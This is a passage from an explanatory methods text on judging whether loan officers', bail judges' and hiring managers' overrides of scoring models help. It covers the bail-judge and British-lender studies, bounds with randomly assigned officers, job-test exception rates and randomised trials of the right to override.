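#### How the result changes with the method

Without random assignment, the study could say almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. Assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have committed misconduct, puts the share anywhere from 0% to 98%. The other methods give a much narrower set of answers:

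| Method | Share of judges doing worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| **Simple bounds, ignoring random assignment** | 0% to 98% |
| **Main estimate, straight line** | 90% |
| **Line only as far as the most lenient judge, then bounds** | At least 87% |
| **Misconduct weighted by its social cost** | 91% |
| **Different correction for chance** | 92% |
| **More sophisticated algorithm** | 95% |
| **Separate groups by race, age, education or charge** | At least 74% in every group |

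The third row is the most reassuring because it doesn't assume that the line continues beyond the most lenient judge. At the lower risk scores, there was usually at least one judge who released everybody, so few outcomes remained unknown. Lenders whose officers all refuse a noticeable share of good-scoring applicants would get wider bounds.

Chance made some poor judges look good, so the uncorrected share of judges who looked worse than the algorithm was well below 90%. The main correction for this assumes that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve. An alternative that doesn't assume this shape gave 92%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

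Each judge handled about 610 cases on average, and Angelova and colleagues describe the individual estimates as generally too imprecise to determine reliably whether a particular judge is good. But performance did persist over time. When they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge predicted from the earlier half to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

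### Separating private information from poor use of the data

To find out which of these explained the judges' results, Angelova and colleagues predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded data alone. They ranked defendants by their predicted chance of release, simulated releasing as many as the judge had, and used the same extrapolation to estimate the misconduct rate. If the judge's real decisions led to a lower misconduct rate than the predicted ones, whatever the judge added to the recorded data presumably helped.

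The study divided the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups used the recorded data in almost the same way, and their predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. But the stronger judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the weaker ones did worse. Compared with the algorithm, the weaker group increased misconduct by 3.5 percentage points and the stronger group reduced it by 1.5 points. These figures may exaggerate the gap because the study sorted judges using the same outcomes it then compared.

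The weaker judges seem to have reacted to the wrong things. They were less willing than the stronger judges to release defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also released fewer defendants after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

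When the researchers surveyed the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree had no statistically significant link to performance. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. In a setting like this, a lender that restricted the officers who override most, as the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues might suggest, could therefore fail to distinguish good judgement from bad.

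These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearings were held by video link and typically lasted less than five minutes, and the judge asked few or no questions. This made it easier for the researchers to reconstruct what the judges knew, but it also gave the judges less chance to learn anything useful. The poor results of most of these judges are therefore weak evidence about how well a loan officer would do after spending half an hour with each applicant.

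### Whether lenient and strict officers are equally skilled

Many studies that use the chance assignment of judges assume that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release, which economists call monotonicity. In lending, this means that loan officers rank applicants in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff for approval. Angelova and colleagues explain that, in the bail setting, the assumption effectively requires all judges to be equally skilled at predicting misconduct.

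If two officers rank applicants the same way and differ only in their cut-offs, comparing them shows how the people between those cut-offs turn out. In the lending example, the lenient officer accepts everyone the middling officer accepts plus ten more applicants per 100, and those ten default at 15.6%. If the officers rank people differently, each accepts some applicants whom the other refuses. The 15.6% then combines the outcomes of both sets of applicants and may not be the default rate of any actual group.

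Angelova and colleagues cite Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) and Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), who question the assumption for decision-makers like these. Angelova and colleagues' own data don't fit it either. If judges all rank defendants alike, those with the same release rate should have the same misconduct rate, but a judge near the top of the range had a rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one near the bottom. Some of that spread is chance, but individual judges' performance persisted, which suggests that much of it is real. More lenient judges should also have higher misconduct rates, since they release riskier people, but there was no such pattern in the data.

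A lender can look for similar signs in its own records. Suppose one officer approves 85% of applicants and has 3.57 defaults per 100 applicants, while another approves 90% and has 3.51. Under monotonicity, the second officer would approve everyone the first would, plus five more per 100 applicants, so she can't have fewer defaults. If their applicants are comparable and the difference is too large to be chance, the two officers must rank people differently.

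When officers differ in skill, the result of contraction depends on which lenient officer the analyst starts with. Suppose another officer also approves 800 of every 1,000 applicants but has 104 defaults. If removing the 200 loans with the worst scores removes 50 of those defaults, the remaining 600 loans have 54 defaults, or 9.0%. The same model that did better than the strict officer's 7.5% now appears to do worse. Combining the records of several lenient officers would make the result less arbitrary, but it would still depend on how well those officers had screened applicants.

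Angelova and colleagues argue that extrapolation can work even when judges differ in skill, as long as there is a reliable estimate of how misconduct rates vary with release rates on average. Differences in skill can cancel out across many judges, but not if more lenient judges tend to be more or less skilled.

Suppose 6.0% of all the applicants the model would approve would default if given loans. If the strict officers accept 80% of them and decline the rest at random, their borrowers also default at 6.0%. If the lenient officers accept 95% and are skilled at choosing whom to decline, so that their borrowers default at 5.4%, the line through the two groups' default rates slopes down and reaches 5.2% at 100% acceptance. If instead the strict officers are skilled and their borrowers default at 3.6%, while the lenient officers decline at random and their borrowers default at 6.0%, the line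 reaches 6.8%. Both estimates are off by 0.8 percentage points, or 48 defaults among 6,000 applicants, which is nearly twice the 25 that the overrides appeared to avoid in the running example.

In the bail study, the judges who beat the algorithm were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so this problem may have been small there. A lender with a dozen officers would struggle to rule it out. If its least experienced officers were also its strictest, for example, it would have good reason to distrust a straight line.

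### When decision-makers also change the outcome

These methods also assume that whether a borrower defaults doesn't depend on which officer approved the loan. If a lenient officer approves risky applicants but gives them half-size loans, fewer of them will default than if a strict officer had approved them on normal terms. The line will then be too low at its lenient end, and the overrides will look less helpful than they were.

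The bail study has a version of this problem. Judges could attach conditions to release, but the main analysis treats each decision as simply release or detain. Compared with weaker judges whose defendants had the same risk scores, the stronger judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevented misconduct, the stronger judges may have owed some of their success to the conditions rather than to their choice of whom to release. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that monetary bail doesn't change misconduct among released defendants, but that doesn't show whether supervision or treatment does.

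### Treating the officer as an instrument

The reject inference model with separate equations for acceptance and default needs an instrument, a variable that changes who gets a loan without affecting repayment. Application forms rarely contain one. When chance determines which officer reviews an application, that assignment is an instrument, provided the loan terms don't depend on the officer.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use this idea to work out exactly what several decision-makers' records can reveal. For applicants with the same recorded data, they show when the default rate that everyone would have had equals:

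Cov(D × Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

In their notation, unlike the rest of this example, D is 1 if the lender accepts the applicant and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if the applicant defaults, and Z is the officer. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two things vary together. With two officers, the formula is the difference in the officers' defaults per applicant divided by the difference in their acceptance rates. Cowgill's hiring experiment used the same kind of ratio to estimate how candidates rejected by screeners would have done in interviews.

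In Cowgill's case, the ratio described only the extra people interviewed. Chen and colleagues show that it describes all applicants if and only if whatever makes an applicant's acceptance depend on the choice of officer is unrelated to that applicant's hidden risk. They consider this condition too strong for most purposes. In lending, for example, officers mostly agree about applicants with no sign of trouble and disagree about doubtful ones, who are likely to be riskier.

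The condition fails in the running example. If we treat the applicants whom the model would approve as one group, the ratio for the strict and lenient officers is (5.13 − 2.88) / (95 − 80), or 15%. But the whole group's default rate can't be that high. The lenient officer saw 5.13 defaults per 100 applicants and declined only five, so even if all five would have defaulted, the rate would be 10.13%.

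#### Bounds that use the most lenient officer

When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues derive bounds on the quantities they can't estimate exactly. The simplest bounds of this kind take each officer's observed defaults as the minimum. For the maximum, they assume that everyone the officer declined would also have defaulted. Random assignment means all officers face the same underlying default rate, so the analyst can keep the highest minimum and the lowest maximum.

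In the running example, both bounds come from the lenient officer. Between 5.13% and 10.13% of the 6,000 applicants would default, or 308 to 608 people. Subtracting the 275 defaults that happened leaves 33 to 333 of the 500 rejection overrides that would have defaulted, compared with 0 to 500 without random assignment. This range still includes the break-even value of 60, so it doesn't settle whether the overrides helped. It does show that the declined applicants were at least slightly riskier than the 6% their scores suggested, before allowing for chance.

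Data from a more lenient officer could show whether the overrides helped. If that officer accepted 98% of the applicants the model would approve and 5.76% of those borrowers defaulted, there would be at least 339 defaults among the 6,000, even if none of the remaining 2% defaulted. At least 64 of the declined applicants would then have defaulted, so the overrides would have helped. This calculation doesn't assume equal skill among officers or a particular shape for the line. It requires enough loans to measure the 5.76% precisely, because a slightly lower rate would bring the minimum below 60.

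The lenient officer can be a different person for each type of applicant. Suppose one officer accepts 99% of salaried applicants and another accepts 99% of the self-employed. Calculating the bounds separately for each type leaves only 1% of outcomes unknown, even if each officer is quite strict with the other type. The range for the 500 rejection overrides would then be 60 defaults wide instead of 300.

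Chen and colleagues use their results to train models that predict well despite missing outcomes, even when only bounds are available. A lender could use the same information to judge its officers, but bounds would support a conclusion only if they excluded the break-even point.

### When the officer's aims are unknown

Bail judges have only one legal aim, but a judge who pursued other aims could look less skilled than they are. Racial fairness, at least, didn't explain the weaker judges' performance, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

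That check required the average misconduct rate of each racial group, including the people judges detained. It builds on *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), which used the chance assignment of judges in New York City to estimate those averages. A lender could use the same approach to compare how often its officers approve creditworthy members of different groups, which it can't do with data on accepted applicants alone.

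Loan officers have no single legal aim, but random assignment can reveal some of their mistakes even when we don't know exactly what they want. Suppose an officer weighs the cost of a default against the benefit of a repaid loan, and uses the same weights for renters and homeowners. Whatever the weights, she should approve applicants below some level of risk and decline those above it. The homeowners she declines should therefore be at least as risky as the renters she approves.

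Suppose 14% of the renters a loan officer accepts default. She also accepts 70% of homeowners, of whom 4% default. A colleague accepts 98% of similar homeowners, and 4.4% of those default. If all homeowners received loans, at most 6.3 of every 100 would default, even assuming that everyone the colleague declined would have. The first officer's loans account for 2.8 of these defaults, so at most 3.5 would come from the 30 homeowners she declined, a rate of 11.7%. The homeowners she declines are therefore safer on average than the renters she accepts, and no view about how bad a default is would justify that.

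Her choices could still make sense if renters paid more interest, or if the bank had asked her to lend more to them. The analyst doesn't need to know how much she dislikes defaults, but does need a reason to think she dislikes them equally in both groups. The test detects only mistakes large enough to show up despite the missing outcomes, so an officer who passes may still have made bad decisions.

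## Whether loan officers and hiring managers receive comparable applicants

In the running example, the estimates from the three officers' records were that 85 of the 500 applicants rejected by override would have defaulted, and that the overrides as a whole avoided 25 defaults. Both estimates assume that the officers received comparable applicants. Suppose the lender had been sending slightly riskier files to its most lenient officer, and that with an ordinary mix 5.1% of her borrowers would have defaulted, not the recorded 5.4%. With this change of 0.3 percentage points, refitting the straight line gives 62 defaults among those 500 applicants and reduces the overall benefit from 25 avoided defaults to two.

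In the bail study, the court's rota gave judges comparable defendants. Many lenders and employers have no such system, so an analyst has to find out how applicants reached each decision-maker before comparing the decision-makers.

### Reconstructing the assignment rule

The analyst should first ask who or what assigned each application to an officer, and what they knew about the applicant at the time. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender where the answer was unusually clear. The lender's first loans average about £290 at an annual rate of 663%. A receptionist at the branch takes the applicant's name, address, phone number and nationality. A blind rotation system then picks one of the loan examiners working that day.

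The rotation can assign native-born applicants to any examiner in the branch, but it assigns foreign-born applicants only to examiners who share their background. The lender hopes this will put them at ease and make the screening more accurate. A Polish-speaking examiner therefore sees Polish applicants whom most colleagues never meet. Differences in examiners' overall approval rates could reflect different applicants as well as different leniency, so Dobbie and colleagues compared examiners only within the same branch, month and nationality.

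They also dropped every application that the rotation had not assigned, including online and phone applications and those from returning customers. The lender approved nearly all returning customers, so keeping them would have made examiners who handled many of them look lenient. The final data cover 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners.

Comparing within such narrow groups leaves much less usable data. Groups of applicants from the same branch, month and nationality had an average of 2.8 examiners and a median of two. Groups with a single examiner contribute nothing to the comparison. If one specialist handles all of a bank's farm loans, the bank can't use colleagues' records to estimate how the farmers he declined would have repaid.

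### Comparing applicants across officers

If chance assigned the applicants, those who reached lenient officers should look like those who reached strict ones. The lender can check this as follows:

1. Measure each officer's leniency separately for every applicant, leaving that applicant out, so that nobody's own result affects the measure.
2. Adjust for the average in the same branch, month and any other group within which the lender assigns people by chance.
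3. See whether applicants' recorded characteristics predict how lenient their officer was.
4. Test all the characteristics together, because some of them will seem to matter by luck.

In the British data, the share of applicants taking a loan rose by 36 percentage points from the strictest examiner to the most lenient. The 13 applicant characteristics that Dobbie and colleagues tested did not jointly predict how lenient an applicant's examiner was. Chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong 43% of the time. Two of the 13 did show a slight connection. For instance, applicants with a bank account had examiners who were about 0.4 percentage points more lenient, a tiny difference. We should expect roughly one or two results like this by chance from 13 tests.

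The check works only with information recorded before applicants were assigned to examiners. Examiners at this lender asked about earnings and employment mainly when they thought an application was likely to succeed, so lenient examiners had more complete records. An analyst who compared the recorded incomes would find differences that the examiners had created by choosing whom to ask. An employer would have the same problem with interview ratings or with any test that only promising candidates take.

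Statistical significance is also a poor guide to whether a difference matters, because a lender with enough applications can fail the test over trivial differences and a small lender can pass it despite serious ones. It is more useful to predict each applicant's default rate from the information available before assignment and compare the averages across officers. The lender in the running example would need to rule out gaps of about 0.3 percentage points for its most lenient officer, which takes many applications.

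Even if applicants match perfectly on recorded data, they may have been sorted on something unrecorded. If a branch manager sends anyone who seems nervous to her most experienced officer, nothing in the file will show it. Knowing the assignment rule is therefore more useful than passing a balance test. A rota that nobody can influence makes hidden sorting unlikely, but a manager's assurance that "files go to whoever is free" does not.

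#### Files that change hands

Even if a lender first assigns files to officers at random, someone may later choose to reassign some of them. Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one each receive 100 similar files, ten of them doubtful. If the strict officer passes his ten doubtful files to his colleague, the final records will show 90 easy files for him and 110 files for her, 20 of them doubtful. Her borrowers will default more often than his partly because of the files he gave her.

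The analyst should therefore group applications by the officer who first received them, regardless of who made the final decision. This requires a log of the original queue, which lenders may overwrite when they reassign a file. If only the final officer's name survives, the analyst can still look for signs that the rota wasn't followed. Officers on the same shift may have dissimilar numbers of files, one officer may have hardly any borderline scores, or applicants may withdraw from one officer and reappear the next day with another.

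### Where chance assignment breaks down

Officers who find their own clients are probably the hardest case. An officer who meets shop owners through a trade association can invite applications from the ones she already trusts. She then approves 95% of her applicants, and few of them default, because she did most of her screening before anyone applied. Compared with a colleague who gets walk-in customers, she looks both lenient and skilled. A line through their default rates, plotted against their approval rates, could even slope downwards, which would suggest that the applicants everyone declined were safe. The lender has no record of the shop owners she chose not to invite. It can leave the applicants she invited out of the analysis, but then it can't assess how well she judges them.

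Differences between specialists and between branches are easier to account for when the lender records each officer's specialty and branch. Two officers who both handle self-employed applicants can then be compared with each other, as can two officers in the same branch. Comparisons within a branch are less reliable over several years, because its customers and staff can change together. If a local factory closes just as a cautious new officer arrives, that officer will see riskier applicants than earlier officers did. Comparing officers over short periods, as Dobbie and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

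Comparing managers is harder in hiring because they often fill a fixed number of posts. A manager who hires ten of 50 applicants accepts 20%, and one who hires ten of 200 accepts 5%, though neither is meaningfully more lenient. Managers who choose from the same pool also affect each other. If the first takes the ten best candidates, the second chooses from a weaker group and may hire people the first rejected.

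Where no rota assigns applicants to officers, researchers can sometimes assign them at random. Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) had prospective borrowers submit loan requests to randomly chosen officers at Chilean banks, with the amount and length of each loan also set at random. Women's requests were 18.3% less likely to succeed than men's, and the difference came mostly from some officers, particularly male ones. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence about how officers treat similar requests, but judging whether their refusals were right would also require repayment records.

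### Examiners who cut defaults and lost profit

The British examiners couldn't change the size, interest rate or length of a loan. They met each applicant once, and the law forbade them to give advice. An examiner therefore had little chance to affect repayment other than by approving the loan.

Dobbie and colleagues used the rotation to estimate how profitable marginal applicants were, those who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. Suppose one examiner lends to 70 of every 100 applicants and the lender earns £18,000 from them, while another lends to 60 and the lender earns £14,660. The ten extra loans bring in £3,340, or £334 each, which is the average the study found. Profit here means what a customer paid over all their loans during the study, minus what the lender paid out, before running costs.

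The marginal applicants whom strict examiners turned away brought in £334 each on average (95% confidence interval about £216 to £451), compared with £267 for the average borrower, so they were at least roughly as profitable as those the strict examiners accepted. Profits differed more between groups. Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197 each, and marginal immigrants brought in £570 more. Younger marginal applicants averaged £340, and older ones brought in £348 more. Profits did not clearly differ between men and women.

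Comparing averages would have missed most of this. The gap between the average immigrant and the average native-born applicant was only £102 in a standard regression, because the regression includes many people whom almost any examiner would approve.

Examiners' pay may explain this. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months, and they earned nothing for long-run profit. But most of this lender's money came from customers who borrowed again or topped up their loans over the next year or two. Immigrants and older people tended to be good long-term customers, but they were more likely to miss early payments than other equally profitable customers, so the bonus gave examiners a reason to refuse them.

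When the study used early default as the outcome, the groups no longer differed significantly. Dobbie and colleagues take this as confirmation that the examiners were unbiased by the standard the lender applied to them. The evidence is weaker than that, since the estimated difference for immigrants could plausibly be anywhere from 25 percentage points fewer defaults to 20 points more. A second result is more persuasive. They started with the loans of the most lenient fifth of examiners and used contraction, the method of removing loans from lenient decision-makers' records, to compare ways of rejecting a further 8.5% of applicants:

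| How to choose the extra rejections | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Next most lenient fifth of examiners** | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| **Credit score the lender used for screening** | −0.5 points | +£9 |
| **Machine-learning model of the outcome in each column, without nationality, age or gender** | −3.9 points | +£33 |

The examiners did much better than the credit score at avoiding defaults and much worse at making money, so a lender's conclusion about whether their discretion helped would depend on which of the two it measured. The credit score was also easy to beat on default, because the firm that sold it had calibrated it to the whole credit market, and this lender's customers were mostly people with poor credit.

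#### Human selection in general

This study is about how examiners select applicants, not about overrides. The lender set a minimum credit score and left every decision above it to the examiner, with no recommendation to accept or reject. If we treat the minimum as a simple model that would accept everyone above it, each refusal above it is a rejection override, and the £334 suggests that many refusals near the margin cost the lender money. That figure doesn't cover applicants whom even the lenient examiners refused, and the study provides no evidence on approvals below the minimum.

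The study also estimates that using the machine-learning model for marginal decisions would raise profit by £163 per applicant, or 61%. Calculating this requires profits for people who never had a loan. Dobbie and colleagues filled these in by assuming that the model predicts them perfectly and that examiners selected only on recorded characteristics, which means that outcomes are missing at random. The comparison in the table doesn't depend on that assumption in the same way, because it only removes loans that the lender made, although each rule's results still include the effect of the lenient examiners' earlier screening.

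The £334 also depends on examiners ranking applicants in the same order, which the rotation doesn't guarantee. Examiners who were lenient with one nationality, age group or gender tended to be lenient with the others. Strict and lenient examiners were also about equally good at predicting default, which suggests that they differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. Both findings are reassuring, but neither shows that two examiners would refuse the same people. The bail judges failed a more demanding check, which was whether equally lenient judges also had equal outcomes.

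### Candidates whom a screener would not interview

In hiring, the likeliest place to find chance assignment is the first reading of applications, where several screeners may work through one queue.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines this stage in recruitment for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company, comparing the company's existing practices with two kinds of algorithm. A conventional algorithm learns from past candidates and picks those most likely to succeed. An exploring algorithm also picks some people whose prospects are uncertain, so that their results improve its later choices. In effect, it continually runs a small version of the experiment in which a lender funds applicants it would normally decline.

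Both algorithms chose interviewees whom the company was more likely to hire. The exploring algorithm increased demographic diversity compared with the company's own choices, while the conventional one selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Li and colleagues found that exploration helped the algorithm learn about changes in applicants' hiring potential in simulations where that potential changed over time.

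Claims like these need some way of estimating how people would have done in interviews they never had, and differences between screeners can provide one. Suppose that strict and lenient screeners each read 1,000 applications that an algorithm rates highly and 1,000 that it rates poorly:

| | Interviews, strict screener | Interviews, lenient screener | Job offers, strict screener | Job offers, lenient screener | Offers per extra interview |
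|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated highly** | 200 | 300 | 50 | 90 | 40% |
| **Rated poorly** | 50 | 100 | 8 | 13 | 10% |

If the screeners received comparable applications and differ only in leniency, then among candidates whom only the lenient screener would pass, 40% of the highly rated and 10% of the poorly rated would receive an offer. The highly rated group resembles candidates the strict screener rejects by overriding a model, and the poorly rated group resembles those the lenient screener approves by overriding it. Interviewing more of the highly rated group and fewer of the poorly rated group would produce more offers from the same number of interviews.

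Cowgill used this kind of ratio, and it too describes only the extra people interviewed. If the company makes a fixed number of offers, extra interviews will also seem less productive than they are. The outcome, a job offer, is itself a human decision, so an algorithm that finds people whom interviewers like will do well even if interviewers like the wrong people. That mistake wouldn't show up in offers, though it might in job performance.

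Like the evidence from the British lender, this evidence is about selection in general. Li and colleagues compare algorithms with the company's usual practices, so their results don't show what screeners would do after seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

### Counting exceptions to a job test

Hoffman and colleagues study overrides of a model, a job test that rated applicants at 15 firms green, yellow or red. About 48% were green, the best rating, 32% were yellow and 20% were red. Recruiters saw the ratings, and their firms encouraged them to use the test, but they could still hire the people they preferred.

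The test predicted how long workers stayed. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Job tenure rose by about a quarter after firms introduced the test.

An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow while a green goes unhired, or a red while a green or yellow goes unhired. Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions within a pool, which they define as everyone whom one manager was considering at one location in one month. Applicants stayed in the pool for up to four months unless somebody hired them. The formula is:

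exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] / largest possible number of exceptions

For example, suppose a manager fills four posts from ten applicants:

| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applied** | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Hired** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Not hired** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The yellow hire counts as three exceptions, one for each unhired green. The red hire counts as five, one for each of the three unhired greens and two unhired yellows, for a total of eight. The manager could have made at most 22 exceptions, by hiring both reds and two yellows, so the exception rate is 8 / 22, or 36%.

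Dividing by the maximum number of possible exceptions adjusts for managers' different opportunities to make them. A manager with only green applicants can't make any, and neither can one who must hire everybody. Each exception combines an approval override with a rejection override, because a manager with a fixed number of posts who hires a lower-rated candidate must reject a higher-rated one.

The study covers 445 managers, about 403,000 applicants and 91,000 hires made with the test in place. The average exception rate was 22%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points across managers. After all controls, managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed about 6% less time, or roughly a week, since completed jobs lasted 116 days on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no difference to 11% less time.

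A separate comparison used the locations' records from before the test. The test increased tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between locations, such as one office being unpleasant and always losing staff quickly. It can't be used to track individual managers, because the earlier data don't identify them.

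### What similar applicant pools leave out

These managers did not receive applicants at random. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the month, the type of job, local unemployment, trends at each location, the number of applicants, the share hired, and the shares rated green and yellow. This makes the applicant pools similar in size and colour ratings, but the ratings leave out a lot about the applicants.

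Suppose two managers work at one location, and half the applicants in each manager's pool are green. The first recruits for day shifts, and her green applicants typically stay for 120 days when hired. The second recruits for night shifts, where his green applicants would stay for 100 days. He hires some yellow applicants who he notices don't mind working at night, and they stay for 105 days. He makes more exceptions than his colleague and his hires stay for less time, even though each exception gained his employer five days.

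Hoffman and colleagues reply that averaging across a manager's applicant pools, of which there were 18 on average, reduces the effect of an occasional weak group of green applicants. Averaging doesn't remove a lasting difference, such as one caused by a year-round night shift. Their better reply is that greens hired by managers with high exception rates stayed about as long as greens hired by other managers. If managers with high exception rates regularly had weaker greens to choose from, we would expect the greens they hired to leave sooner. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers only the greens whom managers chose to hire.

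The data also don't record job offers. A manager who offers jobs to several greens, gets turned down and then hires a yellow has followed the test, but appears in the records to have made exceptions. That manager may also work at an unattractive location, where everyone leaves early. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, where managers were less likely to run out of willing greens. The result held in these pools, which account for 84% of hires, though some greens in them must still have declined offers.

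Pressure to fill posts could have a similar effect. A manager at the company that supplied the data said that recruiters always had targets for filling posts, such as 20 new starters by 1 March. A recruiter close to the deadline may prefer a yellow applicant who can start on Monday to a green one who must give a month's notice. Controlling for the share of applicants hired helps only a little, because two managers can hire the same share under different deadlines.

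The records also make it hard to tell whose judgement an exception reflects. The study left out about a third of applicants because they had no manager listed, although missing names were not significantly linked to how long workers stayed. When several managers dealt with one applicant, the study credited the one with the most contact. At one firm, recruiters usually recommended candidates to another manager, who made the final decision. Applicants considered for several roles could have several colours, and the study used the best one, so a manager may have passed over a "green" who was only yellow for the job being filled. This was probably uncommon, as the scores for the two most common roles were closely related.

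The result depends somewhat on how departures from the test are measured. Hoffman and colleagues also tried giving each pool two points per green hire and one per yellow, then dividing the total by one of two benchmarks, with the full set of controls in both cases. When they divided by the highest possible score, managers who departed from the test by one standard deviation more had hires who stayed 7% less time. When they divided by the score that random hiring would produce, the difference was 1.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hoffman and colleagues describe the results as robust overall, which is fair for most of the versions they tried, but the manager-level finding is less secure than the main estimate suggests.

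### Whether the exceptions themselves did harm

Even if the applicant pools were identical, the finding that managers with more exceptions had worse hires would not mean that exceptions made hires worse than following the test. Suppose managers who strictly follow the test get hires who stay an average of 120 days. One manager makes a few well-chosen exceptions, and her hires average 128 days. Another makes many exceptions, some good and some bad, and his hires average 123 days. The manager with more exceptions has worse hires, as in the study, but both managers' hires stay longer than they would have if the managers had strictly followed the test.

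In Hoffman and colleagues' theoretical model, managers make exceptions either because they know something useful or because they are biased or mistaken. An unbiased manager makes more exceptions only when better informed, and should therefore have better hires. If managers who make more exceptions have worse hires, bias or error must be part of the reason. Comparing managers doesn't show whether a particular manager's exceptions do more harm than good, because it doesn't show how much useful information that manager has along with the bias.

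To find out, we would need to know how long the green-rated applicants who weren't hired would have stayed. The closest evidence in the study comes from candidates whom a manager first passed over, then hired in a later month. The study compares them with the lower-rated people hired before them from the same pool, adjusting for the month each person started.

| Passed-over candidates | Compared with | How much longer they stayed |
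|---|---|---|
| **Greens** | Yellows hired first | 4% (95% interval −3% to 11%) |
| **Greens** | Reds hired first | 14% (2% to 27%) |
| **Yellows** | Reds hired first | 12% (0.4% to 24%) |

This is the study's most direct evidence that particular overrides were mistakes, because a red applicant whom a manager preferred for a good reason should have stayed longer than the other candidate. It also answers the night-shift objection fairly well, since both candidates came from the same manager's pool.

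But the comparison includes only those passed-over candidates who were eventually hired. Managers hired only about 23% of greens in an average pool, and the ones they came back for were probably better than the ones they never hired. If so, the comparison makes exceptions look worse than they were. People still available a month or more later may also have had fewer alternatives, which could make them slower to quit. Hoffman and colleagues considered a related possibility, that the better candidates had been unavailable at first, and found no link between delay and how long workers stayed. This partly eases the concern about timing, but it doesn't show how the greens who were never hired would have done.

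The study therefore provides reasonably good evidence against hiring reds ahead of better-rated applicants, but little evidence against hiring yellows ahead of greens. A firm could respond by requiring a second opinion before anyone hires a red and letting managers choose freely between greens and yellows. The difference in tenure between greens and yellows was also smaller, so managers have less to gain from following the test when choosing between them.

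## Trials that randomise the right to override

Comparing strict and lenient officers works only if applicants were assigned to them at random. A lender can ensure random assignment by running its own trial, which can also test the right to override more directly. A computer assigns each new application at random to one of two arms. In the model arm, the lender always follows the model's recommendation. In the override arm, officers see the recommendation and may overrule it, as they do now. The trial can show whether the overrides helped, even though nobody learns how the rejected applicants in either arm would have repaid.

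### Why the trial doesn't need the missing outcomes

Some share of all applicants would default if the lender gave them a loan on its normal terms. Nobody knows what this share is, but the draw makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance. The lender either accepts or rejects each of these would-be defaulters, so in each arm:

would-be defaulters = accepted defaulters + rejected would-be defaulters

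If the total is the same in both arms, an arm that accepts 25 fewer defaulters must also reject 25 more.

In the running example, suppose each arm receives 10,000 applications and 85 of the 500 rejection overrides would have defaulted. The model arm then has 360 defaults and the override arm has 335. The total number of would-be defaulters makes no difference to the comparison:

| Would-be defaulters in each arm | Rejected in the model arm | Rejected in the override arm | Difference |
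|---|---|---|---|
| **800** | 440 | 465 | 25 |
| **1,200** | 840 | 865 | 25 |
| **2,000** | 1,640 | 1,665 | 25 |

The same reasoning applies to applicants who would repay. Each arm makes 6,000 loans, and borrowers repay 5,640 of them in the model arm and 5,665 in the override arm. The override arm therefore turns away 25 fewer applicants who would have repaid.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove a related result for trials that randomly decide whether a person sees an algorithm's recommendation. They show that such a trial reveals the difference in errors between the two arms, even though it can't reveal either arm's own error rate. Applied to the lender, their formula for the change in total cost is:

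change in accepted defaulters − ℓ × change in accepted borrowers who repay

As before, ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of a default. In the running example, the formula gives −25 − (ℓ × 25), or −25 × (1 + ℓ), the same saving as the earlier equal-acceptance formula. It assigns rejected applicants a value of zero in both arms, so the lender never has to guess their outcomes.

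Officers can reject people for any reason, recorded or not, without biasing the comparison, because the lender compares all applicants in one arm with all applicants in the other, and officers did not influence which arm anyone was in.

### Counting per application, not per loan

Random assignment balances the applications in the two arms, but not the loans, because each arm has a different way of selecting borrowers. The lender should therefore divide defaults by applications. Default rates per loan can be misleading when the number of approvals differs between the arms.

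Suppose officers approve everyone the model would, plus another 1,000 people, of whom 50 default. The override arm then has 410 defaults on 7,000 loans, or 5.9%, compared with 6.0% in the model arm. Per loan, the officers seem to have reduced defaults slightly. Per application, defaults rose, because the officers accepted 50 more people who defaulted, along with 950 more who repaid. That may well be worthwhile, but the lender needs both numbers to judge it.

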